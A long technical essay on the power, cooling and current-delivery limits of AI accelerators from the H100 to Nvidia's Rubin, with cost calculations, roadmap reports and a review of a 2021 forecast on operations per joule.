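In the matrix test by Ujeniya and colleagues, an H100 ran about 10 percent faster at 700 watts than at 600. Getting that extra speed by buying more chips would cost another $3,000 per H100. Running the extra 100 watts continuously for five years costs $350 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Equipment for power and cooling adds $1,000 if it costs $10 per watt, a round figure for illustration. The total of $1,350 is less than half the cost of the extra chips.

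By the same calculation, an extra 100 watts would not have been worth paying for in a desktop computer in 2000. A tenth of a $600 processor is worth $60, while Intel's engineers put the cost of cooling and power delivery at more than a dollar for each additional watt, or over $100 in total before any electricity. Even in a data centre, programs that mostly wait for memory gain almost nothing from the extra power, and the buyer must be able to get the 100 watts.

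Power has become cheaper relative to the chip since 2007, but only slightly so in the last decade. Among the best Nvidia GPUs since 2007, prices rose by 22.7 percent a year and TDP by only 8.6 percent. By 2016, power was already cheap relative to a data-centre chip, and it has stayed cheap. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300, in the GB300 version, at 5.5 times the launch price of the P100 after inflation, and its 1,400 watts are 4.7 times the P100's power.

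A second reason buyers wanted more computing in each package was that moving data between packages is slow. A large AI model does not fit in one GPU, so it is split across many, which constantly exchange results. This exchange gets slower with distance. The two dies in a Blackwell package communicate at 10 terabytes per second. Each Rubin GPU exchanges data with the other GPUs in its rack at 3 terabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and with other racks at 0.45 terabytes per second. Nvidia claimed at Hot Chips that NVLink had a tenth of the delay of an Ethernet network doing the same job.

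Most leading AI models now use a design called mixture of experts, which makes this worse. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts sit on different GPUs, so every token has to be sent between GPUs. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that such models run best when as many GPUs as possible share the fast connection. The company raised that number from 8 in the H100 generation to 72 with Blackwell. Nvidia sells these racks and has an interest in the argument, but the poor scaling across servers that Vercellino and colleagues measured is consistent with it.

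The fast links inside a rack run over copper, which carries such signals only a metre or two, so the GPUs that share them have to sit close together. Once all 72 places in the rack are full, the only way to add computing within reach of the fast links is to put more into each place. Tom's Hardware gives this as a reason why the largest buyers would welcome a 2,300-watt Rubin, since fewer GPUs could finish the same job with less network traffic. It adds that Nvidia would benefit too, because the extra power would let it sell dies that need a slightly higher voltage to reach full speed and would otherwise be used in slower products or thrown away.

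High-power chips did not suit every data centre. Gwennap noted that many data centres supplied about 15 kilowatts per rack, enough for dozens of standard servers but only one server with eight H100s. Google designed its TPU v4i for 175 watts, down from 450 for the TPU v3, so that it could install the chip in air-cooled data centres around the world. The TPU v4i ran trained models for users, and for that work, being close to the user can matter more than maximizing computing per package.

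### The 2,000-watt chip

In 1999, Borkar projected a 2,000-watt chip for 2010. Rubin reaches that level in 2026 at its higher power setting, but not at its lower setting of 1,800 watts. Borkar was thinking of a single die, however, and no conventional die draws 2,000 watts yet. Each of Rubin's draws 900 to 1,150 watts. The Cerebras wafer, which is a single die only because Cerebras does not cut it up, drew far more than 2,000 watts in 2019, but it has 57 times the area of an H100 and a lower power density than the P100.

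In 2001, Gelsinger forecast that the processor of 2010 would perform more than a trillion operations per second. Rubin performs up to 130 trillion on 32-bit numbers, and 4,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers with its tensor cores. The 32-bit figure is the fairer comparison. If a trillion operations per second in 2010 had doubled every two years, as Gelsinger assumed transistor counts would, it would have reached 256 trillion by 2026, about twice Rubin's speed. On the same schedule, a billion transistors in 2010 would have become 256 billion. Rubin exceeds that with 336 billion, although Nvidia needed two dies to reach that count.

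Rubin reaches its throughput with a slower clock and far more parallel operations than Gelsinger expected. His forecast implied at most 50 operations per clock tick, at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Rubin has 224 processor blocks. If each contains 128 units for 32-bit arithmetic, as in Nvidia's recent designs, and each unit multiplies and adds once per tick, the chip performs about 57,000 operations per tick at roughly 2.3 gigahertz. That is more than a thousand times as many operations per tick, at about a tenth of the clock speed. Few programs in 2001 could have used so much parallelism, but training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which split easily into thousands of independent pieces.

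### Plans for Rubin's successors

At its conference in March 2026, Nvidia announced plans for two more generations. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, was to have four compute dies and a terabyte of memory in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 of these packages. Feynman, planned for 2028, would use stacked dies.

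The plan for Rubin Ultra seems to have changed since. In April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that production planning still assumed two dies. At the end of June, Shilov's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) cited a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version over manufacturing concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* reports that the rack has been delayed too, and notes that the two-die design halves the computing per package.

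At Rubin's 900 to 1,150 watts per die, a package with four dies would draw 3,600 to 4,600 watts, while one with two would stay near today's level unless Nvidia raises the density again. Extrapolating in March from the announced die counts would have given a figure that was wrong by a factor of two within four months. The reported obstacles were packaging and manufacturing, not heat.

Feynman's power is harder to estimate, because Nvidia has not announced which dies it will stack. The Next Platform expects at least eight GPU dies per package, because it expects Nvidia to move to newer lithography machines that can print only 429 square millimetres at a time, half the area current machines can. Eight such dies have the same total area as four of today's largest. If Nvidia stacks only memory on the GPU dies, the extra heat is modest. If it stacks one layer of arithmetic circuits on another,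 the heat from both layers has to leave through the same surface, so the power per square centimetre of footprint could nearly double even if the dies don't change.

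## Removing the heat and delivering the current, 2020 to 2026

Engineers describe a cooler by its thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the die warms for each watt of heat:

die temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

Suppose the die must stay at or below 85 degrees Celsius and the cooling water arrives at 45 degrees. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of data-centre power systems, cites work on coolant that warm. Outdoor air can cool such water in almost any climate, so the site needs little or no refrigeration. The die can then be at most 40 degrees hotter than the incoming water. The table compares an H100-sized chip with a 2,000-watt chip that has two dies of the same size.

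| | 700 W, one die | 2,000 W, two dies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest allowable thermal resistance (degrees per watt) | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Die area (cm²) | 8.14 | 16.3 |
| Heat per cm² (watts) | 86 | 123 |
| Allowable resistance for each cm² (degrees per watt) | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The larger chip needs a cooler with about a third of the thermal resistance. But its heat escapes through twice the area, so the heat flow per square centimetre is only 43 percent higher.

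Colder water would also help. If it arrived at 25 degrees, the chip could run 60 degrees hotter than the water, and a cooler that suits a 2,000-watt chip could handle 3,000 watts, but the owner would have to pay for refrigeration.

Heat passes through the silicon, a thin filler that closes the gap to the metal, and the metal itself, then into the air or liquid. The thermal resistances of these steps add up. A full-thickness die of 0.775 millimetres adds about 0.065 degrees for each watt per square centimetre. Nvidia's Rubin produces 141 watts per square centimetre on its higher setting, so the silicon alone accounts for about 9 degrees. At 1,000 watts per square centimetre, it would account for 65 degrees, more than the whole allowance.

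### Air

Air cooling now handles far more than the 130 watts that the National Research Council once took as its limit. Ordinary air-cooled servers hold 700-watt H100s, and taller ones, which have room for larger heat sinks, hold 1,000-watt B200s.

The temperature of the incoming air affects cooling as much as the heat sink does. *ETCInfer* (Lu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that server fans are designed for air of 20 to 30 degrees, and cites a finding that running a data centre at about 41 degrees can cut the cost of cooling energy by up to 56 percent. But a heat sink that holds a 700-watt chip at 85 degrees in 25-degree air can remove only 513 watts in 41-degree air, and the chip slows down if it produces more heat than that.

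Lu and colleagues wrote software that manages this trade-off for language model inference. The software picks a room temperature before a job starts, then adjusts each GPU's clock speed and how much work the GPU gets at a time. In their simulations and validation experiments, it cut the combined energy use of GPUs and cooling by up to 33 percent.

Air cooling reaches its limit in the rack before it does on the chip, because water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. If the coolant can warm by 10 degrees as it passes through, a 225-kilowatt rack needs about 5.4 litres of water per second or nearly 19 cubic metres of air per second, which is an impractical amount of air to move through one cabinet.

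### Cold plates, boiling and immersion

Nvidia's 72-GPU racks use cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips and carry liquid through fine channels. The liquid never touches the electronics. In Rubin, which is already on sale, the cold plates have to remove 110 to 141 watts per square centimetre.

The upper limit of cold plates is less certain. Club386's *Microsoft etches liquid channels on silicon to improve cooling by three times* reports that Microsoft claims an experimental method can handle more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre, two to three times what standard cold plates can. That puts cold plates at roughly 330 to 500 watts per square centimetre. At those fluxes, the temperature would drop by 21 to 33 degrees across a full-thickness silicon die. The higher flux therefore leaves very little temperature difference for the other layers unless the coolant is cold.

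In two-phase cooling, the liquid boils on the hot surface. Evaporation absorbs a lot of heat at a nearly constant temperature, so the system needs less flow. Fierce Network's *The 3 OCP new releases you can't miss* reports that one supplier, Accelsius, began a handful of deployments in late 2025. It also mentions concerns that cold plates without boiling are nearing their limit, though JetCool, which makes them, insists they are still far from it. Both companies are defending their own products, but Rubin's power density supports JetCool's view for now.

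Boiling can remove only so much heat. If vapour forms faster than liquid can replace it, the surface dries out and its temperature jumps. *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (2025) describes an experimental remedy, a porous copper wick that draws liquid back to the hot surface. The test equipment could not supply enough heat to reach the limit, but in a simulation, the limit was above 4,000 watts per square centimetre. The heat sink was meant for silicon carbide chips, which are common in power electronics and radio equipment.

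Immersion cooling cools every component of a server at once by putting the whole server in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. Several companies sell these tanks, but the liquids carry heat less well than water. When the common fluorinated ones boil on bare silicon, the surface dries out at roughly 20 watts per square centimetre, less than a quarter of the H100's power density. The chip therefore needs a metal spreader or a porous coating to enlarge the boiling surface.

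### Channels in the silicon

Etching the channels into the back of the die removes most of the layers between the transistors and the liquid. The idea dates from the 1980s, when researchers at Stanford used it to remove 790 watts of heat per square centimetre, with the silicon 71 degrees hotter than the incoming water. With only 40 degrees available, the same channels would remove about 445 watts per square centimetre. For two H100-sized dies with the heat spread evenly, that would be some 7,200 watts, about three times Rubin's higher rating.

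Later experiments went further. Song and colleagues cite a test at 3,000 watts per square centimetre. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) describes a structure in which jets feed the channels, and it performs better than plain channels while using less energy. Laboratory records usually come from small heaters that give off heat evenly, so they are weak evidence of how well a whole processor can be cooled.

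Microsoft has tested the method on a GPU. In its laboratory, the channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the silicon's maximum temperature rise by 65 percent. These two results are nearly equivalent under the formula, since a cooler with 35 percent of the thermal resistance can remove 1 / 0.35 = 2.9 times the power at the same temperature rise.

No major accelerator is sold with cooling channels inside the chip. The channels clog if they are too shallow and weaken the silicon if they are too deep, according to insideHPC's *Microsoft* (2025). Large-scale manufacturing, common standards and reliability are also unresolved, as Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* notes. A leaking cold-plate hose can be repaired, but a blocked channel would probably require replacing a $30,000 chip.

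| Method | Watts per cm² | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 86 | H100 at its rated power | Sold |
| Cold plate | 110 to 141 | Rubin at its two power settings | Sold |
| Cold plate, upper range | 330 to 500 | Implied by Microsoft's comparison | Not a product rating |
| Immersion with boiling, bare silicon | about 20 | Typical drying-out point | Tanks sold, usually with spreaders or coatings |
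| Boiling in a porous wick | over 4,000 | Simulation beyond the tested range | Experimental |
| Etched channels | 790; over 1,000; 3,000 | Stanford; Microsoft's claim; test cited by Song and colleagues | Experimental |

### Hot spots and stacked dies

A designer has to set a chip's power by its hottest block, not by the average temperature of the die. Suppose a cooler lets the die warm by 0.28 degrees above the water temperature for each watt per square centimetre, and the die averages 100 watts per square centimetre. With 45-degree water, the average die temperature is 73 degrees. A block running at twice the average power density could reach 101 degrees if no heat spread sideways. Some heat always does, so the block would be cooler than that but still hotter than the average.

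Cold plates can be shaped to match where a chip produces heat. Liu (2026), in *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers*, designed one for Nvidia's GB200, a package that combines GPUs with a CPU and heats up very unevenly. A program repeatedly calculated the temperatures and grew new channels toward the hot regions. The resulting design evened out the temperatures in the model.

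Some of the heating happens inside the transistor, where no cooler can reach. Lu and colleagues cite a temperature rise of 12 degrees within one type of 7-nanometre transistor and 17 degrees within a newer 5-nanometre type. The rise is larger in the newer type because heat has fewer ways out of smaller structures.

Stacked dies share one cooled face. If the coolant is at 45 degrees and the cooler's thermal resistance is 0.2 degrees for each watt per square centimetre, a single die producing 100 watts per square centimetre reaches 65 degrees. Adding a second such die behind it doubles the heat through the cooler to 200 watts per square centimetre, and the outer die reaches 85 degrees. The inner die's heat must also cross the bond between them. If the bond adds a resistance of 0.05 in the same units, the inner die reaches 90 degrees. To keep both dies at or below 85 degrees, the stack must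 be held to 178 watts per square centimetre of footprint, compared with 200 for a single die.

Memory has the same problem at lower power. An accelerator's memory consists of stacks of thin dies beside the processor. Each of the H100's five stacks gives off only about 20 watts, but heat from the lowest layers has to pass through all the layers above. This type of memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away faster when it is warm, so refreshing a hot chip's contents takes more time and energy. Placing the memory on top of the processor would shorten the wires between them but expose the memory directly to the processor's heat. Liquid channels between the layers would remove heat from each layer directly, so stacked chips may be the best use for Microsoft's method.

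### 2,500 amperes

A 2,000-watt chip running at 0.8 volts draws 2,500 amperes (2,000 / 0.8). Delivering that current through a resistance of a ten-thousandth of an ohm loses 625 watts, compared with 77 watts for a 700-watt chip at the same voltage. The loss grows with the square of the current, so it rises eightfold while the chip's power rises less than threefold. The path would also drop 0.25 volts, nearly a third of the chip's 0.8-volt supply. Keeping the loss near 3 percent of the chip's power requires a resistance of about a hundred-thousandth of an ohm.

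The obvious remedy is to shorten the current's path. The last voltage converters usually stand beside the package, and the current flows sideways to it through copper sheets in the circuit board. If the sheets are 3 centimetres long and 5 centimetres wide, with a combined thickness of half a millimetre, a current of 2,500 amperes loses about 250 watts over the round trip. With converters directly beneath the chip, the current travels straight up for perhaps 2 millimetres through a much larger cross-section of copper. If that cross-section is 2 square centimetres, the loss in the copper is about 2 watts, though the joints add more.

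Infineon and other suppliers sell modules for this position. The modules have to be thin, and they need their own cooling because the chip's cold plate does not reach that side of the board. Converters that are 90 percent efficient give off 222 watts of heat while delivering 2,000 watts.

On a conventional die, power passes through the same layers of fine wiring as the signals, and narrow wires have a high resistance. Backside power delivery moves the supply to thicker wires on the other face of the silicon. In a test chip that Intel described in 2023, this reduced dips in the supply voltage by about 30 percent and allowed the clock to run about 6 percent faster. Intel now sells processors made this way. The method makes cooling harder, because the manufacturer grinds away most of the silicon to reach the transistors from behind, and that silicon would otherwise spread heat away from hot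 spots.

Solder joints are harder to improve. A high current through a joint slowly carries metal atoms along with it until the joint fails. If each joint can safely carry a tenth of an ampere, a 2,500-ampere chip needs 25,000 joints for the supply and another 25,000 for the return.

### Racks at 800 volts

Power loss in the rack's wiring also grows with the square of the current. Song and colleagues calculate that a rack drawing 1 megawatt at the conventional 48 volts would need about 20,000 amperes. At 800 volts it would need 1,250 amperes, and the same copper bar would lose less than 1/200 as much power.

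NVIDIA's racks run on 54 volts, which the company considers practical up to about 200 kilowatts per rack. At that voltage, a 1-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bar, and its power supplies would take up 64 units of rack height, more than a standard rack has. NVIDIA therefore plans to supply racks with direct current at 800 volts, a voltage for which the electric car industry already has parts suppliers.

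NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a planned design in which a converter next to the GPU reduces 800 volts to about 12 in one step. Another converter must then reduce the 12 volts to less than one. The 800-volt supply therefore reduces the current in the rack's wiring but does not change the 2,500 amperes at the chip.

Efficiency improves a little. NVIDIA claims an end-to-end gain of up to 5 percent, and SemiAnalysis estimates a similar saving, more than 50 megawatts at a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment. NVIDIA has been less consistent about how much more power a conductor of the same size carries than with 415-volt alternating current, giving 85 percent in one place and 157 percent in another.

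SemiAnalysis calls the change "forced by physics", but this is true only for very dense racks. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, finds that most operators still lack a convincing business case for direct current, and that the new interest comes from wanting to pack computing more densely. An operator could keep the old voltage by spreading the same GPUs over more racks, but the links between them would be slower.

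High-voltage direct current also needs more careful protection. Alternating current falls to zero at least a hundred times a second, which helps a switch break an arc. Direct current doesn't fall to zero in this way, so the specification requires arc detection and connectors that cannot be pulled out under load, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*.

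The change will take years. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* schedules a separate power rack for the second half of 2026. This rack stands beside the computing racks and lets an existing building keep its alternating current. Equipment that supplies a whole row is due in 2027. StorageReview gives 2029 as the target for converting directly from the medium-voltage supply. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) forecasts that the power rack will remain optional for Rubin and will not be widely adopted until 2028.

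### Rack power by generation

The table's first row comes from ServeTheHome's *Why Servers Are Using So Much Power TDP Growth Over Time*. The GB200 figures come from SemiAnalysis and from Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s AI Servers Have Seen a Whopping 100x Rise in Power Consumption*, and the last three rows come from TrendForce.

| System | GPUs | Power (kW) | kW per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with desktop graphics cards, about 2016 | 8 to 10 | 2.4 to 3.1 | 0.3 |
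| H100 server | 8 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 120 to 125 | 1.7 |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 150 | 2.1 |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 225 | 3.1 |
| Kyber rack with Rubin Ultra, estimate of June 2026 | 144 | 660 | 4.6 |

The Rubin rack uses 22 times as much power as the H100 server because it has nine times as many GPUs and uses about 2.5 times as much power per GPU. Zuhair's hundredfold increase from Nvidia's A100 generation to Kyber also compares small systems with very large ones, so it doesn't show how much power per chip grew.

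Most buildings supply far less power per rack than these systems need. ServeTheHome noted that many North American racks still had 120-volt circuits that could not run even one power supply of a large AI server. A rack's load can also swing between about 30 and 100 percent of full power within milliseconds, according to NVIDIA. Without capacitors or batteries nearby, the builder has to size everything for the peak.

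The Kyber estimate is doubtful because it predates the reported cut to two dies per package. Halving the estimate gives 330 kilowatts, while doubling the Rubin rack's power gives 450. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who described the display models, noted that Nvidia had shown a 600-kilowatt Kyber in 2025 but gave no power figure for the redesigned version in 2026. He could not tell whether it was now a 300-kilowatt rack.

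### The Kyber delay

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028. It attributed the delay to the midplane, a circuit board that connects the GPUs in the rack to one another in place of some 20,000 cables. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes the firm as saying that the board "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint".

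The board's reported specifications help explain the difficulty. According to trade analyses summarised by Tom's Hardware, the board is close to a square metre in area and has 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes as three boards of 26 and presses together. Its traces are no more than 25 micrometres apart, and signals degrade if the traces' electrical properties vary by more than 5 percent.

Nvidia's fallback was to bolt two current racks back to back, but it dropped this plan after its largest customers objected to running such a system. The company responded to the report by saying "Our roadmap is intact", without specifying which roadmap it meant. A week later, its chief executive promised large deliveries of the current Rubin systems but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The claim of a delay therefore rests on one firm's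 report, which Nvidia has neither confirmed nor clearly denied.

### Physics, cost and delay

The thermal conductivity of silicon limits how much heat can be removed through a die. With water at 45 degrees and a die limit of 85 degrees, even a perfect cooler on the outside of a full-thickness die could remove no more than about 615 watts per square centimetre, which is the 40-degree difference divided by the die's thermal resistance of 0.065. For two dies of the H100's size, that is 10 kilowatts. If the hottest block runs at twice the average power density and its heat spreads little, the limit is closer to 5 kilowatts. Rubin uses 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so power could perhaps double before designers would have to thin the silicon, etch channels into it, add more area or use colder water.

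Current may become the tighter limit. A 5,000-watt chip at 0.8 volts takes 6,250 amperes and loses more than six times as much power in the same delivery path as a 2,000-watt chip at that voltage. Converters beneath the package can shorten the path, and no physical law fixes the number of amperes a package can take. But each increase in current uses more of the package's area for metal and solder joints, area that the chip also needs for signals.

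Most of the other obstacles are costs. Pumps, chilled water, copper and new electrical rooms can all be bought, and buyers of accelerators can usually justify the price, but operators of ordinary servers have little reason to convert their buildings.

Engineering problems have delayed the midplane for Nvidia's Kyber rack, which limits how many chips can share fast links but not the power of each chip. If anything, with only 72 places in the rack until 2028, Nvidia has more reason to run each die at higher power.

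## Operations per joule: a dispute of 2021 and the room that is left

If a site's power supply is fixed, its computing can grow only as fast as the number of operations its chips perform per joule. In late 2021, users of the online forum LessWrong argued about how fast that number could grow. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a long post by a pseudonymous user, Veedrac, argued that transistors could still shrink a good deal and that computing for AI would keep growing. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that transistors no longer held GPUs back.

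Cannell argued that energy already limited new GPU designs and was the constraint their engineers cared about most. If a manufacturer doubles transistor density without reducing the energy each transistor uses, he said, the chip cannot run them all and the extra ones only add dark silicon. He thought this was why Nvidia divided its dies into separate sections for integers, matrices and ray tracing. He also thought stacking logic in layers would not help much, because of the heat. To show how tight the limit was, he pointed out that 350 watts had been a big step for a gaming card and that Nvidia could not sell consumers one that drew 3 kilowatts.

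Veedrac answered that power supply and heat removal are different limits, and that much better cooling than GPUs used already existed. GPUs also ran far past their most efficient speed. Halving the power of a top desktop card would slow it only slightly, so a manufacturer with more transistors of the same quality could run them all more slowly at a lower voltage and get more work from the same power. Veedrac added that specialised sections of a chip exist because they save energy, and that several can run at once. Electricity was a significant cost, but hardware cost more.

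Cannell and Veedrac agreed more than this suggests. Cannell put electricity and cooling at about a quarter of the cost of running a current gaming card, which leaves hardware as the larger part. Veedrac granted that exponential growth in the number of transistors would quickly use up the room for slowing them down. Their real disagreement was over whether GPUs had already used up that room.

### Slower transistors at a lower voltage

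Suppose a GPU draws 700 watts, and the next generation has twice as many transistors, each using as much energy per switch as before. Running them all at the old clock speed would take 1,400 watts. Turning half of them off brings the power back to 700 watts, but the new chip then does no more work than the old one. The designer could instead keep them all on and lower voltage and clock speed together. Switching power then falls with the cube of the clock speed, so running at 79 percent of the old speed brings the power back to about 700 watts (2 × 0.79³ ≈ 1).

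| Transistors | Clock | Voltage | Power | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 | 0.80 V | 700 W | 1 |
| Twice as many, half switched off | 1 | 0.80 V | 700 W | 1 |
| Twice as many, all running | 0.79 | 0.63 V | 700 W | 1.6 |
| Four times as many, all running | 0.63 | 0.50 V | 700 W | 2.5 |
| Eight times as many, all running | 0.50 | 0.40 V | 700 W | 4 |

Extra transistors are therefore useful even when they are no more efficient. But eight times the silicon yields only four times the work, and each doubling requires lowering the voltage by another fifth. At 0.4 volts, the supply is close to the transistors' threshold voltage, where they slow down much more than this simple rule implies, so Veedrac's remedy works for two or three doublings at most.

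Real chips gain less than the cube rule promises. In the matrix test by Ujeniya and colleagues, an H100 at 500 watts did about 83 percent of the work on 71 percent of the power, where the cube rule would have given 89 percent of the work. A buyer with 7 kilowatts for GPUs has this choice:

| | 10 H100s at 700 W | 14 H100s at 500 W |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 7 kW | 7 kW |
| Work | 10 | 11.6 |
| Price at $30,000 each | $300,000 | $420,000 |

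The four extra GPUs cost $120,000 and add as much work as 1.6 GPUs running at full power, which would cost about $47,000 and need another 1.1 kilowatts. The buyer is therefore paying an extra $73,000 to avoid using 1.1 kilowatts, or about $66 per watt. Five years of electricity plus the equipment for power and cooling came to about $13.50 per watt in the earlier H100 example, so slowing the chips down makes sense only for a buyer who cannot get more power at close to a normal price.

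On cost, Veedrac was right about data-centre chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of its price. They noted that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing such hardware before the producer's markup. If competition forced prices down, electricity would make up a much larger share of the total cost.

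### What happens when operators cap the power

Measurements on chips of the A100's generation support Veedrac. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of research on running trained models, cites one experiment in which power caps cut a 65-billion-parameter model's energy use by 22 to 24 percent and its speed by only 5 to 8 percent. In another, lowering the cap on A100s from 250 to 175 watts cut energy use by 23 percent.

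Later chips have less room to save energy through their settings. Nvidia engineers compared two generations in *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025). On the H100, efficiency settings cut power by 18 to 36 percent and performance by 3 to 16 percent. On the 1,000-watt B200, lowering the clock speed alone cut performance by 10 percent and the data centre's power by only 5 percent. The engineers explain that the B200 already runs at an efficient combination of voltage and frequency, and that the rest of the system draws as much power as before. However, when explaining why extra power adds so little speed, they say that the GPU typically runs at a less efficient point, which is not entirely consistent with their account of the B200.

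The B200 reached its efficient point much as Veedrac had described, by spreading a moderate rise in power over twice as much silicon.

A power cap can also be too low. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that, in a test on Blackwell GPUs, a model answering one request at a time produced about 48 tokens per second at every cap from 400 to 600 watts. Memory limited its speed, and its power draw never rose much above 420 watts. At a cap of 300 watts, its speed fell to less than a third and the system used 2.5 times as much energy per token. But when the same GPUs served four requests per second, 300 watts was the most efficient setting, by 4 percent.

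Cannell's claim that power is the binding limit holds for the heaviest arithmetic. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) shows that when a GPU multiplies large matrices at its power cap, the time a job takes is roughly its energy divided by the cap. Programmers usually try to hide the delay of moving data by doing arithmetic at the same time, but the movement still uses energy, so the chip has to lower its clock. Moving less data made matrix multiplication about 5 percent faster than Nvidia's best routine on the B200 and about 7 percent faster on a version of the H100.

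Nvidia now markets the trade-off that Veedrac described. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, published in March 2026, it promised that up to 30 percent more GPUs could fit within the same 500 megawatts if they ran at their most efficient point instead of their peak. By August, according to ServeTheHome, Nvidia was promising up to 40 percent more, partly because smoothing the load of a training run lowers its peak by 13 percent. The amount of work increases by less than the number of GPUs. In the engineers' 2025 tests on the B200, efficiency settings allowed 6 to 8 percent more AI work from a fixed power supply. The larger promises also include spare capacity that builders had reserved for rare peaks.

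### Ten times more operations per joule by 2028

Cannell gave about a 65 percent chance that standard GPUs and similar chips would reach ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and only about a 10 percent chance that they would reach a hundred times as many. Veedrac claimed to be more pessimistic, at least leaving aside changes in chip design, because even transistor density was not on course to grow tenfold in that time.

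The next table shows each chip's peak speed divided by its TDP, in trillions of operations per joule. All the speeds are "dense", meaning they count only operations the chip actually performs.

| Chip | TDP | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 0.04 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
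| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 to 2,300 W | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 15 to 19 |
| Rubin relative to A100 | | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.2 to 2.8 | 4.9 to 6.2 | 4.9 to 6.2 |

The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for integers, while the later chips' are for floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range. Dividing peak speed by TDP also overstates every chip's operations per joule, because a GPU at its power cap cannot sustain its top clock speed.

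At a constant 16 bits, efficiency has less than tripled in six years, and Rubin is no better than the B200. In Veedrac's own review of the forecast, *the pace of progress 4 years later*, the AI model Claude estimated a gain of about 2.9 times at both 16 and 8 bits, which matches the improvement from the A100 to the B200. It extrapolated this to roughly 8 times by 2028. Since then, Rubin has made the gains at the two precisions differ. If the pace from 2020 to 2026 continues, the gain by 2028 will be about 3 to 4 times at 16 bits and 8 to 11 times at 8 bits.

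The gain is much larger if developers can use lower precision. Moving from 16-bit numbers on the A100 to 4-bit numbers on Rubin gives 20 to 25 times as many operations per joule. The gain is 10 to 12 times for a developer who already used 8-bit numbers in 2020. The gain from 16 bits to 4 is only 12 to 16 times if the baseline is the 250-watt version of the A100 that Cannell cited, which has the same nominal peak speed.

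The tenfold forecast has already come true if falling precision counts, will almost certainly fail at 16 bits, and could go either way at 8. Cannell's own breakdown suggests that falling precision should count, which would make him right, and early. He expected about a factor of two from better manufacturing and a factor of five from better circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication. But one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. On the usual squared-error score, where lower is better, a 65 percent forecast scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it does not, while always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

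The hundredfold gain looks as unlikely as he thought. Even counting the move from 16-bit to 4-bit operations, reaching it would take another four- or fivefold improvement by 2028.

Chip designers also choose how much high-precision arithmetic to support, and the hardware for it takes area and power from other work. Between the H100 and Rubin, the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need became five to seven times less efficient by this measure. Software can assemble 64-bit results from lower-precision operations, which makes up for some of the loss.

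Lower precision cannot provide such gains for long. In six years, Nvidia's customers could go from 16 bits to 4, or two halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. A model also has to remain accurate at each step. Other techniques inflate the operation count. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 35 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second and 50 quadrillion "sparse" ones. The sparse format treats two of every four numbers as zero, and the sparse figure includes the multiplications the chip skips as a result. Nvidia says most models need no changes to use this format.

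### Ten times more tokens per megawatt

Nvidia claims that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, a much larger gain than any in the chip's arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as 3.5 times Blackwell's for training and 5 times for inference. The training ratio compares dense speeds, while the inference ratio includes a speedup from sparsity for Rubin. Dividing each ratio by the proportional increase in power, from 1,200 watts to between 1,800 and 2,300, gives the gain in operations per joule.

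| Measure | Rubin relative to GB200, per joule |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, dense | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| 8-bit operations, dense | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 4-bit operations, dense | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 4-bit operations, with sparsity on Rubin only | 2.6 to 3.3 |
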